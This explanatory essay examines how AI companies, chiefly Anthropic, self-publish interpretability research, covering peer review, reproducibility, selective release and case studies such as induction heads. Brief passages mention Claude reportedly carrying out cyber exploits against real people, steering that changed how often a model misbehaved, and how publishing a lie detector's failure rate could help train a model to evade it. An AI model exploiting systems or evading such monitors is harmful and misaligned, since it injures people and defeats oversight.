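# Accountability of interpretability research that AI companies publish on their own websites

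## How interpretability research moved from a refereed journal to a company website

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the best-known work of this kind on large language models comes from the companies that build the models, which publish a good deal of it on their own websites. The most prominent site is the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened in December 2021. No independent editor decides what appears there. Many of the papers concern Claude models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what a network does) only Anthropic can inspect. An outsider who doubts a result therefore usually cannot check it on the model in question.

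Some of the people behind the site used to edit Distill, a refereed journal. Their reasons for giving it up explain a lot about how the site works.

### Features and steering

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next word. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Researchers search the activations for features, which are patterns that each appear to represent one concept. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate neural network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

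Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) give an example in which someone asks a chatbot for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it answers 95. The right answer is 88. The researchers ran this exchange through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An ordinary SAE, which reads the activations one word or word-fragment at a time, mostly found features for digits and arithmetic. A second SAE read the average of the activations over the whole reply, and its most active feature was related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

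Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or removing one, and observing how the output changes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions such as desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering with these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

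An outside critique, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), objects that the 171 neatly separate representations in the Anthropic paper fit poorly with neuroscience research, in which human emotions show variable neural signatures. This dispute is about what to call the representations, so the critics could conduct it from the published text. They could not have tested whether the representations exist, or whether steering has the effects that Sofroniew and colleagues report, because both tests require access to the model's weights.

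### Distill and its hiatus

Distill operated from 2016 to 2021. Its founders wanted research made for the web, with diagrams that readers can manipulate, to count as real publication. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* complains that researchers who produced such work also had to write a conventional "proxy" paper to get any credit. Between March 2020 and April 2021, the journal ran the original Circuits thread, the series that inspired Anthropic's site.

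Distill had reviewers, and its editors accepted or rejected submissions. The editors, all volunteers, also coached authors, and they spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles. In July 2021, the journal announced a one-year hiatus (Distill, 2021), which later became indefinite. Chris Olah, now one of the best-known authors on Anthropic's site, drafted the notice with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

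Distill paused publication partly because its editors were burned out and partly because they could not stay independent of the articles they judged. An editor who had championed an article for weeks then had to decide whether to publish it. Authors sometimes offered their editors co-authorship. The editors thought this would often have been fair, but it would have made them judges of their own work. Editors also wrote a fair share of the journal's articles. A colleague who was not involved in the article made the decision in those cases, but critics still saw the journal as a way for editors to promote themselves, and the editors held back several of their own articles that they believed were worth reading.

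This is partly because the field is small. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and colleagues guessed that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on Anthropic's team. An editor who ruled out the company's staff and their recent co-authors would have had few experts left to review a paper.

The editors acknowledged in the notice that journal review can filter out papers not worth reading, guard against results that do not reproduce, and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism. But they doubted that it catches many errors and thought most papers would do better without it. Self-publication is fast, does not require a journal whose scope fits the paper, and lets authors choose the format. The editors also liked its incentives, because authors who ask colleagues for comments want to move quickly, and the colleagues are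 helping someone they know rather than deciding whether the paper gets published. I think the last point is also a drawback, since a friendly reader chosen by the author has less reason to say that the main claim is wrong.

Two other remarks in the notice are hard to reconcile with publishing on a company website. Distill had given authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, and the editors thought that standalone websites, not tied to any one institution, could serve the same purpose. They also suggested that review should concentrate on controversial and important papers, because most papers have only a handful of readers. By that reasoning, a claim that a commercial chatbot can introspect deserves refereeing more than most of the papers that conferences review.

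### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's researchers explained that they would once have submitted to Distill, but with Distill on hiatus they were "taking a page from David Ha's approach of simply creating websites". Ha, a machine-learning researcher, had built separate sites for single projects. Anthropic's site differs in that it carries the company's name under its title, so it is the company's own venue.

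The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came out on 22 December 2021, along with exercises, rough videos and descriptions of in-house tools. Since then the site has published long papers, shorter pieces labelled "preliminary note", informal essays, and collections of small results titled *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes these collections as monthly, but RSS Parrot's copy of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed lists nineteen between May 2023 and June 2026, about one every two months.

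The updates open with a request that readers treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The wording was the same in April 2024, September 2025 and June 2026.

The April 2024 issue illustrates what the format is good for, with two items that few journals would want. The first is the team's current recipe for training SAEs, down to the learning rate, which anyone training an SAE could use immediately. The team admitted that it had picked one starting value "in an unprincipled way" and had not tested every choice. The second is an experiment by Jack Lindsey on a small four-layer model. Lindsey set one feature at a time to zero, or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. These changes did more damage than comparable random disturbances, which suggests that the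 model does use the features. Lindsey called the results preliminary.

The request applies only to the updates. The long papers contain the site's most ambitious claims, and readers have to judge from the text how mature that work is.

Some papers also go to arXiv, a public repository that screens submissions but does not referee them. The emotions paper went there in 2026, and Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* cites it as a preprint. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a model counts characters, date from October 2025 and went to arXiv in January 2026. The arXiv copy of the counting study still lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as its journal. Its acknowledgements name seven people who reviewed an early version, including Nicholas Sofroniew, who later led Anthropic's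 emotions paper. Distill's editors preferred this kind of informal review. It may well have improved the paper, but readers cannot see what the reviewers objected to, and none of the reviewers could have stopped publication.

None of the site's major papers seems to have later passed peer review. The closest case is *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published in the proceedings of a workshop on analysing language models. Three of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper presents a software library for tracing how features combine to produce an output, so its acceptance is weak evidence for Anthropic's findings on Claude.

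### What refereeing supplies

In refereeing, an independent editor chooses experts to assess a paper, and their reports can stop its publication. Journal editors can also require new experiments before they accept a paper. Conferences, where much machine-learning research appears, work faster and require less of authors. Under the 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reviewers cannot assess papers by anyone who shared an institution or co-wrote a paper with them in the past three years. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, decide with more senior colleagues which papers to accept. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names, and those papers must include a declaration of their authors' funding and competing interests.

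Referees rarely rerun experiments. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that they don't have to read the supplementary material, which is where code and data go. In 2026 NeurIPS has a separate reproducibility track, which takes papers from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The checklist that every NeurIPS author must fill in sets a modest standard for work on closed models. Authors may restrict access to the model, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Authors do not have to release code, and answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not grounds for rejection, although reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" about reproducibility. It is unclear what would meet this standard for a paper on Claude's activations. The checklist lists access to a hosted model as one possible path, but ordinary paying users of Claude see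 only its text output, not the numbers that make up the paper's evidence.

NeurIPS has twice measured how reliable its review decisions are, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, ran the first experiment and reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, without telling the committees, and reported the outcome in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

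| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The chance figures assume that each committee accepts the same share *p* of papers at random. Two such committees would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of papers, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, disagreement rises to about 27%, compared with about 39% by chance.

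The committees agreed more often on which papers to reject than on which to accept. In 2021, 462 papers were rejected by both committees and only 99 were accepted by both. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among papers accepted by the 2014 conference, but they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

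Neither experiment measured whether referees catch errors. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both judged papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. In 2021, the conference accepted a paper reviewed by both committees if either one wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected under that exception, which suggests that a second set of readers sometimes finds what the first missed. Acceptance also does not settle which explanation of a network is right. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 both passed peer review with competing accounts of the same mechanism.

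For these reasons, a company-hosted paper's lack of acceptance by a journal matters less than it seems to. The more important loss is that its authors can publish without answering objections from a reader they did not choose.

The arguments for publishing without peer review vary in strength. Speed is the weakest. Review at NeurIPS took four months in 2021, but the conference allows authors to post a paper publicly before or during review, so a company could publish immediately and also submit. It would have to limit publicity during review, since NeurIPS may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation. Format is a better reason. NeurIPS requires a PDF with at most nine pages of main text, so a long interactive article would need the kind of proxy paper that Distill's founders complained about. The argument is very strong for small results, which people outside the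 company would otherwise probably never hear about.

### Four questions about accountability

If refereeing filters papers unreliably and self-publication has real advantages, readers can't judge how far to trust a paper by whether it was refereed. Accountability here means that people outside the company can find out when a result is wrong, and that something happens when they do.

- **Who could examine the work before release?** The answer may be colleagues, outside readers of the authors' choosing, or referees with the power to stop it. Anthropic has at times used invited commentary, signed assessments that it requests and publishes beside a paper, as in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Invited commentators cannot block anything.
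- **Who could repeat it?** This depends on the weights, the code and the data, and sometimes on computing power that few universities have.
- **What did the company leave out?** Every author selects. A company may also withhold results for safety or commercial reasons, and Olah has said that Anthropic weighs each release case by case. Where readers cannot see the rule, this is selective disclosure.
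- **Did the company correct the record?** A website is easy to amend. It is just as easy to leave alone, and no editor is there to insist.

### Reproduction and replication on an open model

The second question has two parts, which even specialists confuse. Reproduction means repeating the original experiment on the original model. Replication on an open model means applying the same method to a different model, whose weights are public, to see whether the finding recurs.

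The counting study by Gurnee and colleagues shows the difference. It reported that a model tracks its position in a line of text, which helps it break the line in the right place, and that its activations trace a curved shape as the count rises. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* appeared in January 2026. Despite its title, it used open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and it reported a result that departed from Anthropic's. A month later, in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky described their aim more exactly, as testing the phenomenon "outside the original closed-model setting", in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families.

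If outsiders test a finding about Claude on Llama and the test fails, Anthropic's measurement may have been wrong, Claude may do something that Llama does not, or the outsiders may have applied the method differently. The failure alone is not enough to determine which. A success makes the original claim more plausible and shows that the phenomenon is not peculiar to one company's model, but it would not expose a bug in the original code or a flattering choice of examples. Only reproducing the original result can do that, and for a proprietary model this requires the developer's cooperation.

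Showing how general the finding is requires replication in other models. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested whether the counting result extended to four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Similar one-dimensional curves appeared where the model could read the quantity off the immediate text. Where it had to combine information from several positions, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. For indentation, the shapes also twisted four to ten times more strongly in Qwen than in Gemma. Differences that large between two open models are a reason for caution in applying results from either one to Claude.

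## How a company decides which findings to release

Outsiders can try to replicate only the findings that a company publishes. Anthropic decides for itself which findings to publish, and it has told the public little about how it decides.

### Anthropic's release review

Chris Olah briefly described Anthropic's process in an online discussion in early 2023. Anthropic does not regard any research area as "blanket safe to publish", and it weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal review for infohazards, which are pieces of information that could cause harm if they spread. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to release. A reader quoted his statement in the LessWrong thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies*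 and remarked that Anthropic's policy didn't seem very public.

Olah's statement shows that Anthropic does not automatically clear interpretability work for release, even though it presents that work as safety research. Olah did not explain who decides, what makes a case difficult, or how often the review stops a paper. He did not mention trade secrets or embarrassing results, but these could still play a part. The statement is nearly four years old, and Anthropic may have changed the process since.

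Conjecture, another AI company, published its whole *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which gives accountability as one reason for publishing it. The policy defines three levels of disclosure and requires every secret project to keep a list of who knows about it. Under the policy, staff who are asked directly should admit that it leads them to hide things. People outside Anthropic have no such text to hold that company to. A company can ignore a published policy, but a former employee could then point to the rule it broke.

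Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff before leaving Google DeepMind to join the company. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes his impression that Anthropic does not publish how it trains models or designs products, but does publish safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. This sounds more permissive than Olah's account, but the two are compatible if Anthropic publishes safety work by default and the review catches exceptions. Carlini had not yet worked there, however, and acknowledged that he had received assurances others might not get. Interpretability also belongs partly to both categories, since understanding how a model works can help a company train a better one.

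### Four reasons to withhold a result

The only reason Olah gives for withholding a finding is that it may be hazardous. A company might also withhold a finding because it is commercially valuable, because it would damage the company's reputation, or because nobody has the time or interest to write it up.

Findings that are hazardous to release are often commercially valuable too. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, argues that close study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, has led to many fundamental improvements in models. Such a discovery would count as a capabilities risk under Olah's test and would also be worth money, so Anthropic could withhold it for profit while sincerely believing that it was acting for safety. Interpretability itself may also have a market. Dario Amodei,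 Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed to its use where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

A company also has a financial reason to protect its reputation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share sale lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. Still, the company publishes unflattering information about its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) acknowledges that Claude has carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and describes the interpretability team's efforts to find out why.

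The most ordinary reason for not releasing a finding is lack of time. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers promised to explain how their definition of a feature could cover concepts that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week. In a July 2024 update, Anthropic admitted that it had "failed to publish the appendix". Work can also go unpublished because plans change. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely, towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Some projects from the old agenda may never be published, and outsiders will not know whether they failed or just lost priority.

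Suppose Anthropic built a lie detector that reads Claude's activations and found that it misses a third of lies. Publishing this could help someone train a model to evade the detector, save a competitor months of work, or embarrass Anthropic, which wants customers to trust Claude. The paper might also be dull. Any of these reasons could be enough for Anthropic not to publish the result, and outsiders couldn't tell which one it was. The people involved might also disagree about which reason decided it.

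The difference matters because each reason distorts the published record in its own way.

| Reason for withholding | Results likely to go missing | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Insights that would help build stronger models | The company seems to understand less than it does |
| Commercial value | Insights that competitors could use | The company seems to understand less than it does |
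| Reputation | Evidence that its models behave badly | The models seem safer than they are |
| Lack of time or interest | Failed experiments and weak effects | The methods seem more reliable than they are |

### How selection produces false findings

When a company leaves out failed experiments, readers can mistake chance results for real findings. Suppose a team looks for ten effects, none of which exists, using independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that all ten tests correctly find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the team has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent discovery. If it reports only that discovery, every sentence in the paper may be true, but readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

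A reader who knew about all ten tests could correct for them. Requiring each test to meet a 0.5% threshold would reduce the overall chance of a false discovery to about 5%. Repeating any apparent discovery on fresh data instead, with the original 5% threshold, would reduce it to about 2.5%, because a nonexistent effect would have to pass twice. But readers don't know how many tests there were, and only the developer can rerun a test on a proprietary model.

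The problem remains when some of the ideas are right. If a team tests 100 ideas, 10 of them correct, and its tests detect 80% of real effects and give false positives for 5% of the wrong ideas, it will find on average 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones. More than a third of its positive results would be wrong, even if everyone behaved honestly.

Interpretability papers rarely depend on a single borderline test, so these figures don't estimate how many of them are wrong. Researchers often measure large effects over many prompts, but they still choose which prompts and features to show, and readers can't tell how many less tidy examples they left out. Anthropic's researchers, for example, chose the case studies in their circuit-tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

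University researchers also leave failed experiments unpublished, and peer review does little to prevent this because referees see only the submitted paper. But when a model is proprietary, no rival group can run the tests missing from the paper and publish the failure.

### What small updates and negative results add

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* partly address this. Two items in the July 2024 issue, for example, reported problems with the team's own earlier work.

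*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first paper on the site, explained very small language models through simple three-word patterns. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely to come next. When Anthropic's researchers tried to reproduce a key result from the paper, they found it unexpectedly sensitive to details of how they trained the model. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the patterns they extracted were interpretable. They advised being suspicious of any run below about 10%, where a researcher might be reading meaning into noise.

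The other item was a test of features that Anthropic had described in Claude 3 Sonnet two months earlier. The original work had mostly checked whether a concept was present when its feature was active. For the update, researchers checked whether the feature was active when the concept was present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts, and found enough examples to test three. The features did not match their labels perfectly, and several features together seemed to represent a broad topic.

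Both items are useful corrections, but the issues seem to contain fewer items than they used to. The July 2024 issue had five, while Anthropic's index describes several of the late-2025 issues as a single small or short update. The October 2026 issue also has just one item, an improved method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It includes code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model, so outsiders can at least test the method.

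Updates mainly help to release results that would otherwise go unpublished for lack of time or interest. They don't help with results the company considers dangerous, valuable or embarrassing, and the team still chooses what to include. A published negative result tells readers about one failure, but to correct for selective publication they need to know how many attempts there were. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 interpretability posts but not the number of projects behind them.

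### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Reports about two other companies offer more direct evidence of withholding, but none of it concerns interpretability.

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider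 field.

A month earlier, Carlini had said from first-hand experience that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably more difficult. Carlini had kept publishing only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". Carlini blamed the company's leadership but declined to give details in public. Such rules would probably restrict security papers most, because those papers often demonstrate a flaw in a product.

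DeepMind's interpretability researchers have continued to publish. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks in favour of more practical problems. The team has also published negative results on SAEs, so the rules evidently did not prevent it from admitting that a popular method had disappointed. But those results did not reflect badly on Gemini, Google's commercial model, so they are poor evidence of how DeepMind would treat a finding that did.

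Secrecy can lead staff to leave a company. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical hiring, told Nolan that DeepMind had become worse at attracting and keeping researchers around the time it tightened its rules. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Pay, stock and low morale also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the rules mattered, though they mattered to at least one person who left, Carlini.

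eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a WIRED report about a dispute over economic research at OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company in September 2025, described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

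OpenAI denied suppressing research and pointed out that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. Both accounts could be true, since a growing team can still avoid a subject. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the field's leading company it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". An employee with an awkward result could easily take that as a warning, though it wasn't an instruction to withhold anything.

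eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. Frankness of this kind is not necessarily disinterested. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. Whether or not that is fair, a company known for its concern about safety may gain from publishing alarming findings, so they are weaker evidence of candour than they would be from a company that prefers to reassure people.

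### Whether interpretability work should be published at all

Some researchers think that interpretability companies publish too much. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, describe the concern that people who understand networks better can build more powerful ones, possibly faster than they learn to make them safe. They found few past cases in which interpretability had improved capabilities, but did not find this very reassuring, because the field might not have been good enough yet to be dangerous, and tools that become more useful for safety will probably become more useful for capabilities too.

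The best-known example is Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads, which are components that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. The paper influenced an architecture called H3. *Interpretability externalities case study* explains that this caused concern because H3 needs less additional compute as text gets longer. In a standard model, the compute used for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the compute. With H3 it grows as *n* log *n*, so doubling the text only slightly more than doubles the compute. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and also drew on Anthropic's paper. In the replies, one researcher objected that no advance inspired by interpretability had yet led to a lasting improvement in leading models, but conceded that this proved little, because few proposed improvements of any kind last and a single success could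 matter a great deal.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case, much as Anthropic says it does. Under their proposal, researchers would publish low-risk work widely but first show work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned against relying on a good track record, because a few major releases will account for most of the impact, and five harmless minor papers are little evidence that the next major one will be harmless.

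They also collected opinions from other researchers. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its findings only among its members. Nanda opposed secrecy, arguing that the field needs to grow and that "do no harm" is an unrealistically high standard. In the comments, one reader praised Anthropic's early transformer papers but thought publishing them had probably been "pretty harmful". Another quoted an argument that secrecy is especially harmful for tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them.

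This last argument seems strong for software and training recipes. It is weaker for a single insight that would make models much more capable, where one reader at a rival company could be enough. Withholding such an insight could be right even though it leaves outsiders less able to judge the company's work. Stephen Casper, another of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought that people should often avoid research too risky to publish, and that those who do pursue it should have no stake in the profits. Anthropic's review does not meet that standard, because Anthropic judges whether a finding is too dangerous to release and also stands to profit from keeping it secret.

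## Induction heads (2022): invited comments in place of referees

In March 2022, three months after the *Transformer Circuits Thread* opened, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one simple mechanism might explain most of what large language models learn from their prompts. No referee assessed the paper. Instead, the authors invited outside researchers to comment and published their comments below it. Later experiments on open-weight models support part of the proposal and count against another.

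### How an induction head works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern already present in the text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

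1. At B, a head in an early layer copies in information about the previous token. The activations at B now record that A came just before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head, which sits in a later layer, compares A with these records and finds a match at B.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which makes B more likely as the next token.

So once a story has mentioned Mrs Dursley, the model predicts "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mrs". This works for any A and B, but Olsson and colleagues found that when induction heads formed, their models became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in a passage about the Dursleys.

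*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the mechanism in two-layer models. The mechanism needs both layers because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

Tracing these steps in a large model is much harder, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They showed a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely to be predicted next. A head can pass this test without using the mechanism above, and the researchers saw signs that GPT-2 gets the same result by a different mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads* says that many people mix up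 the two definitions and wrongly believe that someone has worked out the mechanism in larger models.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be responsible for more than half of all in-context learning in large models. Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few examples of a task in its prompt and then does the next one. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which is how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it.

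"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning from the model's loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The score was the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. In trained models the later loss was lower by about 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 (*e*^0.4) times as much probability at the later position. The paper acknowledged that "in-context learning" more commonly meant few-shot learning, but suggested that the two measures went together on average.

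"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave six arguments, based on 34 models, that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large transformers. One was about timing. The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their gap never grew much. But something else might have caused both changes. For example, the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once.

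The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match against a mixture of each token and the one before it, which allows an induction head to form in a single layer. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

The researchers' most direct test was ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what the model loses. They disabled attention heads one at a time in their small models, more than 50,000 times in all. In models built only from attention heads, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Ordinary language models also contain MLPs, layers that process each token separately. Because heads and MLPs can work together, the researchers considered the ablations only suggestive for models with both.

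The other three arguments were meant to extend the conclusion to large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers found heads that passed the copying test and also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines such as "July bird" and "blue pear" to earlier lines of the same type, and put about 65% of its attention in the right places. The researchers argued that the mechanism they had read from the weights of small models could plausibly extend to such abstract matches, and that large and small models looked alike on everything they measured.

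They graded their own evidence, and the grades fell as the models grew:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

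"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is more candid than many refereed papers. But its boldest claim is about large models, where its evidence is weakest. Outsiders could train their own small models to the published design, but they could not check the claim about large models because they had no access to the six "full-scale" models. These ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic also used them for other projects.

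Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on those six models, and noted that the compute required rises faster than model size. That is a good reason to leave out the largest, but a weaker reason to leave out the model with 200 million parameters. It had about five times as many parameters as the largest small model and nearly three times as many heads, but the team had saved only 15 snapshots of it during training, compared with 200 of each small model. By a rough calculation, ablating every head in all 15 snapshots would have taken less compute than the ablations they had already run. A referee could reasonably have asked why they didn't do this, though there may have been practical obstacles that the paper doesn't mention.

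### What the invited commentators tested

The authors invited comments from several outside researchers who were already studying induction heads, and published those from two. They took the idea of printing comments from the original Circuits thread and an experiment with discussion articles at Distill.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads reliably appeared in two-layer models. Redwood's researchers had replaced each head's attention in a tiny model with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's benefit remained. For the head that copies from the previous token, 99% remained. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the benefit unexplained.

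Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural test to two families of open models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Lieberum found likely induction heads in both, including one in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and built an interactive page where readers could look at every head.

Both comments appeared under the heading "Replication", and they are good evidence that induction heads exist outside Anthropic's models. But neither commentator measured how much in-context learning depends on these heads, so the comments did not test the paper's main claim.

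### The comments on *Toy Models of Superposition*

Anthropic tried the format again in September 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper about how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The page eventually carried ten comments, including one by two of the paper's own authors and another co-written by one of them.

The networks in this paper are small enough for anyone to train from scratch, so commentators could come close to a true reproduction. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI all recreated some of the main plots. They wrote their own code from an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code would probably have made their results differ from the paper's. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, replicated two parts of the paper.

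Several commentators went further than the authors had:

- Kshitij Sachan, an intern at Redwood, found that the conditions under which features overlap look quite different when the network uses another activation function (the nonlinear step applied to its outputs).
- Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest case exactly and found a solution in which two unrelated features share nearly the same direction. The authors replied that they hadn't realised this could happen without a correlation between the features.
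- Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, gave a mathematical explanation for a regularity that the authors had only observed.
- Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data and recovered almost exactly the features they had put in. On a real language model their results were inconclusive. Anthropic acknowledged their work when it took up the same approach.

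People could also contribute without an invitation. One reader came across *Toy Models of Superposition* in late 2023, decided the next spring to replicate every plot, and published the results as a code companion with the same title (2024).

Invited comments worked better for *Toy Models* than for the induction heads paper, because the commentators on *Toy Models* could rerun its central experiments. Scherlis and Lieberum could only look for the same kind of head in other models.

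### How invited comments compare with refereeing

The authors chose the commentators themselves, without an independent editor. For *Toy Models*, they invited people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and the induction-heads paper thanks Lieberum for detailed correspondence that helped with the writing. Such commentators understand the work well but aren't neutral.

The commentators also signed their names, whereas referees are usually anonymous. Readers can therefore judge a commentator's expertise and connections, but signing also makes criticism riskier, especially for a student or an intern who may later want a job at Anthropic. None of the twelve comments on the two papers disputes a central claim. The claims in *Toy Models* may have been right, but the lack of such objections to the induction heads paper is less reassuring, given what later tests found.

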